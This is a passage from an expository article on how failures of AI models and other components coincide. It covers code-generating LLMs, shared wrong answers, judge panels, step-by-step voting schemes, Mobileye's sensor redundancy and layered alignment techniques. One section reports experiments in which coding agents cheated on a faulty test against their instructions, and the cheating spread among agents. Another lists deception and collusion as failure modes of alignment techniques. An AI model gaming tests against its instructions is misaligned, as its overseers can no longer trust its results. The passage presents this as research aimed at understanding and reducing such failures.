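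Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs. Voting reduced the mean number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, despite the strong correlation. However, the single worst program contributes 218 of the 387, and a majority vote works best when it has only one bad member to outvote. The proportion with no failures rose less sharply, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups (11,844 of 17,296).

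The groups that did fail gained much less, failing on about 416 inputs on average and at most 419. If three programs each failed independently on 419 inputs in a million, their vote would fail about once in two million inputs, but if all three share the circle mistake, the vote fails on all 419. The admission tests are unlikely to catch this mistake, because a program with that failure rate has a 92% chance of passing 200 random cases.

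All of this concerns one old specification, with a single program from each combination. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They asked twelve models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt and five attempts at each combination. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem, two-thirds of them edge cases such as inputs of the maximum size.

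If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, and the failures occur at random, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average. Two programs that each fail three of ten tests, for example, would share 0.9. The overlap was significantly larger than this formula gives for 65.9% of pairs on ordinary inputs and 71.8% on edge cases. The formula treats all tests as equally hard, which is why Nogueira and colleagues analysed the edge cases separately.

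They then compared the gain from voting with the gain expected if programs failed independently. A single program solved a problem completely 88% of the time, a vote of three 90% and a vote of five 91%. The votes of three and five achieved 43% and 44% of the expected gain. No combination beat the best single model. The most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, reached 97%, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98%.

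Counting shared failures can also miss shared faults. When Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs, they found one problem on which 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because of the same mistake. The task depended on how values were arranged on a grid, but the programs used only totals such as the grid's dimensions. Such programs may seem diverse on one set of tests and fail together on another.

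### The same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests allow a finer comparison, because they record which wrong answer each model chose. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would match one third of the time. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

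This measure leaves out how often two models are wrong together. Two models might both err on only 1% of questions and still choose the same wrong answer each time. The comparison with random choice also overstates the evidence that models are alike, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 80% of erring models choose one option and the rest split evenly between the other two, a pair will agree 66% of the time even if each model chooses independently once the question is fixed. Whether agreement comes from similar models or from tempting options makes little difference to a vote, since the wrong answer gains votes either way.

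More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers and, where known, shared architectures. On Helm, raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation added about 5.5 percentage points to the agreement rate, compared with 2.2 points for a shared developer. One possible reason is that the few questions strong models still miss tend to be misleading or to have a wrong answer key.

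Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in code, where stronger models had more distinctive failures. Weak models shared simple faults that strong ones avoided. On one problem, 254 programs used an algorithm too slow for large inputs, and four models wrote 209 of them. We therefore can't safely assume that the failures of better models will always be more correlated, or always less correlated.

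Shared mistakes also distort evaluation when one model grades another, because a judge that would give the same wrong answer will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each developer as a judge and found that these judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own developer.

### Panels and pools that fail together

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how useful a panel of such judges is. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each judged whether the first sentence in 1,000 pairs implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators.

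The nine judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391. Nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. A simulation with the same individual error patterns but independent votes predicted that the panel would be right on about 94%.

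All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They were unanimous on 319 items, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence. On the other 22 items that every judge missed, the judges split between the two wrong labels, so their disagreement gave some warning.

To test whether difficult items could explain the correlation, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which the human annotators disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty of this kind explains little of the original correlation. But the shuffle controls only for what people find difficult, and models may share difficulties that people don't have. For instance, the nine judges tended to label items as contradictions when they weren't, and these errors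 made up about half of the wrong labels on the items they all missed.

The 2.18 figure also depends on using the human majority as the answer key. On ambiguous sentences that majority may be slim, so a judge that disagrees with it has not clearly made a mistake. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to 2.67 independent votes, still far below nine. Kohli estimated 4.0 to 5.8 votes for panels of people, but that comparison favors people because it draws ten human labels at random for each item, which removes the effect of any tendency of particular annotators to make the same mistakes.

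Chen directly measured the co-failure rate, which is how often every model in a pool fails at once. This rate cannot be calculated from an effective number of votes. The pools had up to 67 models and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Task | Models | Questions all models missed | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-Hard) | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) |
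| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| Science, multiple choice (GPQA-Diamond) | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% (0–3%) |
| Science, same source, free response | not all 52 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |

On MATH-500, the best single model was right 83.6% of the time, and a perfect selector would have reached 94.8%. The intervals in the table are wide because they are based on few events. Errors in the answer key could also inflate the counts, since all the models that solved an affected problem correctly would be marked wrong together.

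Chen also used these results to test whether pairwise correlations can predict the co-failure rate in practice. A Gaussian copula fitted to every pair of the 67 models predicted that all of them would miss 2.3% of the MATH-500 problems, less than half the observed 5.2%. A simpler version of the prediction was accurate for random pairs of models but too low by a factor of about 2.5 for the whole pool. We would expect this pattern if all the models fail together on some problems, as in the shared-failure example of nine voters.

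The contrast between mathematics and science comes largely from the answer format. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions, every model missed 10 of the same questions, compared with none in multiple-choice form. Guessing explains much of this difference. If 52 models chose at random among four options, the chance that all would miss a given question is about one in three million. The free-response result is weaker because a panel of five language models graded the answers. The judges mostly agreed, but the unanimous errors Kohli reported show that agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right.

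All of these measurements need an answer key, which a system in use does not have. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, detected some shared errors without one. They gave two models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. The rate at which this happens is a lower bound on how often they accept the same false claim. The check misses any case where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent. A model trained to avoid contradictions could therefore pass the check while making just as many mistakes.

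### Common causes and contagion

The programs and models in these experiments did not communicate, so their correlated failures must have had common causes, such as a difficult calculation, an ambiguous sentence or similar training data. When agents can see each other's work, one agent's failure can also make another's more likely, which is called contagion. Common causes and contagion both produce a positive correlation, and counting joint failures does not distinguish between them.

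Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, separated the two in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade. In most experiments the agents used gpt-5.6-luna, and 7% of these agents cheated when working alone.

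In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. The record was still empty, so they could not have copied each other. Vaid traced the cheating to a common cause, a sentence in the team instructions stating that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

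Cheating spread among the agents once they could see it. Of the agents whose record showed a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record showed only honest work. In many of the experiments, Vaid changed only what the agents saw, so in those cases the exposure must have caused the difference.

A rough calculation shows how this breaks independence. Suppose one agent works from an honest record and cheats 4% of the time, and a second agent then sees the result. The second cheats 94% of the time after an accepted cheat and 4% otherwise, or 7.6% overall. Although neither agent looks alarming when tested alone, both cheat in 3.8% of cases, whereas multiplying their separate rates would predict 0.3%.

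Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. The record may have influenced agents both by suggesting that cheating was allowed and by showing them how to do it. The labels affected whether cheating seemed allowed. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. The rate was still high, which suggests that the working example also mattered.

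Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, all of it unlabelled. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. This comparison is less clean than the controlled ones, because the experiment did not control exposure to cheating beyond the planted agent, but the pattern is what contagion would produce.

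The effect did not appear in every model or on every problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates may not apply to other kinds of work.

Outside the laboratory, agents choose much of what they see, which makes the two mechanisms harder to separate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case where undesired behaviour seems to have spread among agents through a message board. The agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those exposed to it may have been the most inclined to misbehave.

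Contagion and common causes need different remedies. Separating agents prevents contagion but doesn't remove a common cause. Replacing some agents with different models may weaken a common cause, but it doesn't stop the remaining agents from copying each other. Warnings from honest agents can also limit contagion. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two warnings. A warning was much less effective once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, with 82% of agents still cheating.

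### What reduces the correlation

Using different models, instead of asking one model several times, reduces correlation the most. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, such as deciding whether a program or a solution was correct. They estimated correlations between hidden scores, as in the Gaussian copula model. Repeated samples from one model had a median correlation of 1.00, so a second sample usually added almost nothing. Openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. If each model errs 20% of the time, this corresponds to an ordinary error correlation of roughly 0.37, close to Kohli's 0.391.

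| Change | Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples of one model → different families | Median or mean correlation of hidden scores | 1.00 | about 0.6 | Li and Hai |
| Samples of one model → different models of similar quality | Error correlation | 0.80 | 0.42 | Chen |
| Same family → different families | Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 | Gorbett and colleagues |
| Same model → different models, three programs | Share of the ideal voting gain | 27% | 44% | Nogueira and colleagues |
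| Same language → different languages, three programs | Share of the ideal voting gain | 37% | 44% | Nogueira and colleagues |
| Same prompt style → different styles, three programs | Share of the ideal voting gain | 41% | 44% | Nogueira and colleagues |
| Direct answer → step-by-step reasoning | Error correlation | 0.391 | 0.456 | Kohli |

Choosing models from different developers reduces shared errors less than the drop in correlation suggests. If two models each wrongly accept 20% of false claims, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both accept only from 9.8% to 8.2%, because they would both accept 4% even if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues found that this share fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another type of classifier. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%,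 so the choice of particular models matters far more than whether they come from different families. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families left a panel equivalent to 1.93 independent votes.

Using the same models in different ways has helped even less. Rewording Kohli's prompt or reversing the order of the labels left the panel at about 2.2 votes, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the errors more alike. Nogueira and colleagues included a prompt style that requested unconventional solutions, with little effect on shared failures. None of these changes is as radical as the different design methods Littlewood and Miller had in mind. Ron and colleagues say the same of varying the agent, model and language, so their experiment doesn't test whether radically different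 methods would fail on different inputs.

Choosing models that measurably differ gives a modest further gain. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured the similarity of 38 models by how well their answers to open-ended questions compressed together, since texts with similar structure can be compressed further. They picked groups of five whose answers had the least in common. By majority vote, these groups got 11.4% of questions wrong on ten unrelated benchmarks, compared with 12.7% for groups of similar accuracy. Tieman and Markou attribute the small effect partly to how little the available models differ.

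Whether a vote benefits from using different models depends on how accurate they are. Chen found that a vote among three different models of similar quality beat a vote among three samples of the best one by about 2.7 percentage points. But across all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models of unequal quality, the majority vote was on average less accurate than the trio's best model, by 10 points on a hard benchmark and 2 points on an easier mix. The weaker models failed on different questions, but they also outvoted the strongest one when it was right.

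Changing the task format had the largest effect on the co-failure rate, which fell from 12.7% to zero when the science questions came with answer options. A lower co-failure rate raises the best accuracy that selecting among models could achieve, but the system still has to identify which model is right. Chen tried four ways of predicting the best model for each question on a mixed set of benchmarks. The most successful achieved 9% of the gain that a perfect selector would have had, and its margin of error included zero.

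## Multiplying probabilities across many steps and several safety layers

Engineers often estimate a large system's reliability by multiplying probabilities for its parts instead of measuring how often the parts fail together. For a chain of steps in which one mistake ruins the task, they multiply the chances that each step succeeds. For layers of protection, where harm occurs only if every layer fails, they multiply the chances that each layer fails.

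When failures tend to coincide, multiplying the separate probabilities underestimates the reliability of a chain, which works only if every step works, and overestimates the safety of a layered defence, which fails only if every layer fails. Suppose two components each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, both work 81% of the time and both fail 1% of the time. If they always fail together, both work 90% of the time and both fail 10% of the time.

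### Long chains

If each step of a task goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, all n steps succeed with probability (1−e)ⁿ. With e = 1%, this is 36.6% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000 steps. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this formula to argue against autoregressive language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) recounts his argument that, because every token has some chance of being wrong, the probability that an answer is correct falls exponentially with its length, so such models are doomed for long outputs.

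The argument does not need independence. The probability that all n tokens are correct is the product of each token's probability of being correct given that all the earlier ones were. If the error rate after a correct start never drops below e, this product is at most (1−e)ⁿ, however the errors are related. The dispute is about whether the error rate stays that high as a text grows, and whether one wrong token ruins an answer.

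Arbuzov and colleagues reply that only a few key tokens carry much risk, such as factual claims and logical turning points. Grammar and the preceding text largely determine the rest. With m key tokens that have error rate e₁, and a much lower error rate e₂ for the others, their formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1−e₁)ᵐ × (1−e₂)ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

Concentrating errors in a few key tokens helps only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If five key tokens in a 100-token answer are each wrong 20% of the time and the others are never wrong, the average error rate is still 1%, but the answer is correct only 32.8% of the time, slightly less than the 36.6% from the original formula. A 1,000-token answer with five key tokens is also correct 32.8% of the time, but one with 50 is correct only 0.001% of the time.

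Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that the number of key tokens grows slowly. Their main measurement, that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, doesn't establish this, because a constant 9% would still produce exponential decay. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the number of key tokens and both error rates together on one benchmark.

The other two points are stronger. Errors tend to come in runs, because a model that makes a mistake goes on to write text consistent with it. If each mistake spoils 20 tokens, an average error rate of 1% means one new mistake per 2,000 tokens, and a 100-token answer has about a 95% chance of containing none. Models also correct themselves partway through an answer. Suppose that at each step a model has a 1% chance of going off course if it is on course, and a 10% chance of recovering if it is not. It is on course at least 90.9%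 of the time, however long the text.

The exponential formula therefore describes text that can tolerate mistakes poorly, but it is much more accurate for tasks in which every step must be exactly right and nothing corrects an error.

### MAKER: a vote at every step

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle is such a task. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In a 2025 test, leading language models reliably solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more were added. Twenty disks require 1,048,575 moves, and a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete them without error less than once in 10⁴⁵⁵ attempts.

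*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) reported that a system called MAKER had completed a million-step task without an error. For every move, MAKER makes fresh calls to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, so confused reasoning in one call does not carry over into later moves. In each call, the model receives a general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the new position. MAKER accepts the first answer to get k votes ahead of every other answer for that step.

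To find the required margin k, assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to the same answer. Each vote is correct with probability p. Suppose voting ends with the correct answer k votes ahead, after w wrong votes and w + k correct ones. That particular sequence has probability pʷ⁺ᵏ(1−p)ʷ. If every vote in it were reversed, the wrong answer would win by k votes, and the sequence would have probability pʷ(1−p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The sequence in which the correct answer wins is (p/(1−p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image, regardless of w. Since every sequence has a mirror image, the same ratio holds for the total probabilities of a correct and a wrong decision, and therefore

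P(step decided correctly) = 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵏ).

Raising the probability that a single step is correct to the power s gives the probability that all s steps are correct. With p = 0.999, (1−p)/p is about 0.001, so each extra vote of margin makes a wrong decision about a thousand times less likely.

| Margin k | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are correct |
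|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues aimed for a 95% chance of success, so they needed a margin of k = 3 votes. Most steps end after three unanimous votes, and the whole task takes a little over three million valid responses. The same margin would give a 95% chance of completing about 51 million steps. The required margin grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so the method can handle such long chains.

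The derivation assumes independence twice, when it multiplies the probabilities of votes on the same step and when it multiplies the success probabilities of different steps. It also assumes that p is the same for every step.

### How independent were the votes?

MAKER takes all its votes from one model with very little randomness, and repeated samples from one model are usually the most strongly correlated kind of vote. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found no step where it was wrong both times. This is weak evidence that the errors are independent. At an error rate of one in a thousand, independent errors would coincide on one step per million, and a sample of 10,000 would probably contain no double errors even if they were 30 times as common as that.

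The full run was a better test of whether errors were independent and equally likely at every step. If they were, the first two votes would both be wrong on at most one or two steps. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such steps when they accepted very long responses and repaired badly formatted ones. Success fell from about 99.9% to about 90% once responses passed roughly 700 tokens. In one example, the model misread the position, repeatedly searched for the "only legal move", and reached the length limit without a valid answer.

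MAKER therefore discards any response that exceeds 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and asks again. Such responses are rare, so this barely changes the average error rate, but it removes some of the excess double errors. The average is a poor guide here because a margin of three already handles isolated mistakes, so the remaining danger comes from steps where mistakes repeat.

Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting. Voting stops when the leader is exactly three votes ahead, so the correct answer can have received at most 10 of the 18 votes. If each vote had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, eight or more wrong votes out of 18 would be practically impossible, even in a million steps. This step must have been much harder for the model than the others, although Meyerson and colleagues saw no reason for it.

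The sample responses show how close the vote was. The position lists each peg's disks from bottom to top, but in the two wrong responses shown, the model mistook the bottom disk of one peg for the top one. Both responses proposed the same illegal move but described the resulting position differently, so MAKER counted them as votes for different answers. A system that compared only the moves would have combined these votes and might have chosen the illegal move. In extra samples taken afterwards, the correct answer's lead kept growing.

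Suppose one step has a 55% success rate and one competing wrong answer. With k = 3, the vote decides it correctly only 65% of the time. That step alone adds a 35% risk of failure, compared with 0.1% for all the ordinary steps combined. A test on 10,000 random steps has about a 1% chance of including it.

If the success rate is below one half, a larger margin makes the vote less likely to be correct. For a step the model gets right 40% of the time, with all wrong votes going to one answer, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1.5ᵏ). The vote is correct 23% of the time at k = 3 and 1.7% of the time at k = 10. As with ordinary voting, accuracy is higher if the wrong votes are spread over several answers.

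Meyerson and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that errors are independent and equally likely at every step because the steps of this puzzle are so similar. They also warned that a single step with an unusually high error rate can make a long task fail, and suggested rewording the prompt between votes to reduce repeated mistakes. MAKER shows that an unreliable model can complete a very long chain of steps, but it was given a correct strategy and a task that divides into a million nearly identical steps.

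### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) also divides a task into small actions and has several agents vote on each. The name comes from a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million. The paper's first assumption is that errors are independent when calls to a model use different random seeds, but a difficult question can still cause errors in every call.

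Patel and colleagues use this assumption to calculate that if each agent is wrong 5% of the time, a majority vote of five agents is wrong 0.116% of the time and a majority vote of 13 is wrong 3.4 times per million. Their formula gives about 1.0 per million for 13 agents, not 3.4.

They also report an error correlation of about 0.08 between different model families, and they offer a bound for correlated errors:

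system error ≤ (1−ρ) × (error if independent) + ρ × p.

With ρ = 0.08 and p = 5%, the last term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 defects per million, which is more than a thousand times the target. Patel and colleagues make an algebra mistake and conclude that their design could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. Solving their bound correctly for ρ gives a limit of about 0.00005 with 13 agents.

The bound also does not hold in general. Its proof covers only agents that are all right or all wrong together with probability ρ and otherwise err independently. Group A from the earlier discussion of voting has zero pairwise correlation. Under the bound, its majority should be wrong at most 10.4% of the time, but it is wrong 12% of the time.

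Patel and colleagues report reaching 3.4 defects per million in three business applications. Their appendix explains that the defect figures follow from the binomial formula, so they restate the independence assumption without testing it. Even with independent errors, the system's error rate on yes-or-no questions would stay at 0.116%. The system starts with five agents and calls more only if no answer has at least 60% of the votes. On a yes-or-no question, one side always has at least three of the five votes, so the system would never call more agents.

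The evidence for MAKER is much better because Meyerson and colleagues ran the whole task, counted the double errors and published the step that nearly went wrong. Other researchers exclude correlated errors but say so clearly. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) proves when a network of agents can complete a task by checking one another's partial results. The agents in this model can fail to answer but never give a wrong answer, and Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik note that the theory does not cover confident errors or correlated failures.

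### Two sensing systems in one car

Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, made the best-known argument based on multiplying the failure rates of safety layers. Its white paper *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets out rules for safe distances and right of way, and proves that no collisions can occur if all road users follow them. A car can follow these rules only if it detects the other road users, so the company needed a separate argument about sensing.

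Ars Technica described that argument in its 2018 article *Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars—but there's a problem*. Mobileye planned to build one system that could drive using only cameras and another using only radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If each makes a serious sensing error less than once in 30,000 hours, and the errors are independent, both fail in the same hour less than once in 30,000 × 30,000 = 900 million hours, or roughly a billion.

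Assuming independence lets the company test the two systems separately and avoid nearly all the testing the combined system would otherwise need. About 90,000 hours without a failure would show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 30,000 hours. Showing directly that the combined system fails less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure.

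Mobileye defended the assumption by comparing how the sensors fail. Radar works in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Cameras and lidar both suffer in fog, heavy rain and snow, but the white paper argued that they make different mistakes. A camera might miss an object, whereas lidar might detect a "ghost" when particles in the air reflect its light. Mobileye concluded that "the approximate independency is still likely to hold".

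This defence is only partly convincing. Different sensors do have different weaknesses, but fog can make both the camera and lidar unreliable at once, and the car still needs a rule for when they disagree. If it brakes whenever either system reports an obstacle, it will miss a pedestrian only when both systems do, so the defence requires that fog rarely makes both miss a real object at the same moment. Under this rule, the false alarm rates also add instead of multiplying. If each system has one false alarm in 30,000 hours, the car brakes for nothing about once in 15,000 hours.

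Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, praised Mobileye for stating its assumptions but found it hard to believe that lidar and radar failures would be as independent as the argument required. He said someone would have to demonstrate this in practice. He also thought the argument almost certainly contained false assumptions that Mobileye had not noticed. Sam Abuelsamid, an industry analyst, pointed to a possible example: the additional software needed to combine the two systems can have its own faults. If that software failed dangerously once in 10 million hours, the car could not be safer than that, however reliable its sensors.

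Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, and chief technology officer, Shalev-Schwartz, later presented versions for three systems. In their slides, *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, they consider a majority vote among camera, radar and lidar. If each is independently wrong with probability ε, the majority is wrong with probability 3ε² − 2ε³.

A vote does not suit questions such as where a lane lies, because three systems may give three slightly different answers. For these, the company uses a primary system, a guardian that checks the primary's answer, and a fallback whose answer the car uses if the guardian rejects the primary's. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three fail. If the primary is wrong, for example, the result is wrong only if the guardian accepts the primary's answer or the fallback is wrong too. The error probability is therefore the same as for the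 majority vote. Independence is an explicit condition of both theorems in the slides.

Mobileye's website now says that separating perception by sensor type increases "independence", meaning that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of each subsystem's probability of missing it. This defines independence but gives no evidence that the subsystems have it, and merely increasing independence doesn't justify using the exact product. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* page still says that each channel needs only tens of thousands of hours of validation data, compared with hundreds of millions for systems that combine their sensor data earlier.

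Mobileye has also broadened its definition of safety. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) argue that a self-driving system must have a long average time between failures and must also avoid unreasonable risks. The added requirement does not make the estimate of the time between failures any more certain.

### When 1% of failures share a cause

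A short calculation shows how much the argument depends on independence. Let each system fail at a rate of λ = 1/30,000 per hour, and suppose that a fraction c of its failures come from causes that disable both systems, such as dense fog or a mistake in a shared map. The rest are independent. The joint failure rate is then approximately

cλ + ((1−c)λ)².

With c = 1%, shared causes produce one joint failure in 3 million hours, and independent failures coincide about once in 900 million hours. The combined system therefore fails about once in 3 million hours.

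| Share of failures with a common cause | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|
| None | 900 million hours |
| 1 in 30,000 | 450 million hours |
| 0.1% | 29 million hours |
| 1% | 3 million hours |
| 10% | 300,000 hours |

The second system still helps, because it increases the time between failures 100-fold, from 30,000 hours to 3 million. But a third system vulnerable to the same causes would add almost nothing. Halving the failure rates of both of the first two systems would roughly double the time between joint failures, whereas it would quadruple that time if their failures were independent.

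A 1% share of common causes corresponds to a pairwise error correlation of about 0.01. Measured correlations between different language models were typically dozens of times higher. We can't apply those figures to cameras and lidar, but they show how close to zero a correlation must be for multiplying the probabilities to give the right order of magnitude.

The estimate of 900 million hours is accurate to within a factor of two only if no more than about one failure in 30,000 has a common cause. Checking this by observation would mean collecting tens of thousands of failures. At one failure per 30,000 hours, 30,000 failures would take 900 million hours, which is as much driving as the independence argument was meant to avoid. Engineers can speed up the check by testing in fog and other difficult conditions, but they can only test the shared causes they have thought of.

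### Layers of alignment techniques

AI developers use similar reasoning when they describe their safety measures as defence in depth, several protections that each might prevent harm if the others fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, and 10% of the time if their failures coincide perfectly. In the common-cause model, if just 1% of each technique's failures came from a cause shared by all ten, they would all fail together about once in a thousand cases.

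To find out which failures might coincide, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of those ratings with another model's.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on labels from a weaker supervisor.
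- In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed design that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.
- In iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, and developers train a stronger model on the results.

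They then judged whether each technique would be vulnerable to each of seven conditions. A technique may have a high safety tax, meaning that it is so expensive or reduces performance so much that developers don't use it. AI capabilities may become extreme or advance in sudden jumps. Models may learn early in training to pretend to be aligned. Several models may collude. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may cause broad misbehaviour, known as emergent misalignment. Judging an answer may be no easier than producing it. Good behaviour learned in training may generalise dangerously to new situations.

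| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Difficult evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
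| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five vulnerabilities, and the last two have exactly the same ones. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on these techniques is highly risky. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since they share only one vulnerability, dangerous generalisation. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest vulnerabilities but a high safety tax, so competing companies may be unwilling to use them. Some combinations may also be impractical. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment together, whereas developers currently build most abilities first and add alignment training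 later.

Dung and Mai base these judgements on arguments and published research rather than experiments of their own, and they describe the analysis as exploratory and uncertain. Some entries in their table conflict with their text. In the table, they mark iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. They also call advancing capabilities a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text, but mark this as unclear in the table.

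The amount of overlap depends heavily on which conditions are in the table. Of the 21 pairs of techniques, 16 share at least one definite vulnerability, but only ten would without the column for dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai deliberately chose general conditions that could affect many techniques, so some overlap was likely. A longer list might include conditions that affect only one technique, or reveal that two apparently complementary techniques share a weakness.

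The table also cannot be used to estimate the fraction c in the common-cause calculation, because it gives neither the probability that a condition will occur nor the proportion of a technique's failures that the condition would cause. Two techniques that share one likely condition might fail together more often than two that share five unlikely ones.

The finding about RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation is more credible than the table's other findings because the overlap has a clear cause. All three adjust an already capable model using feedback on its outputs. If the model can produce convincing answers that its evaluators cannot recognise as wrong, all three will reward the same mistakes.

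## Privacy and coverage guarantees that assume independent data

Arguments about voting and safety layers assume that errors are independent, and other guarantees make similar assumptions about data. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one training example, and its usual proof assumes that each training step picks its examples independently. Conformal prediction, which puts intervals around a model's predictions, assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones. Developers can make the sampling assumption true by writing the right code, although many don't, but they can't control what users will ask in the future.

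### What differential privacy promises

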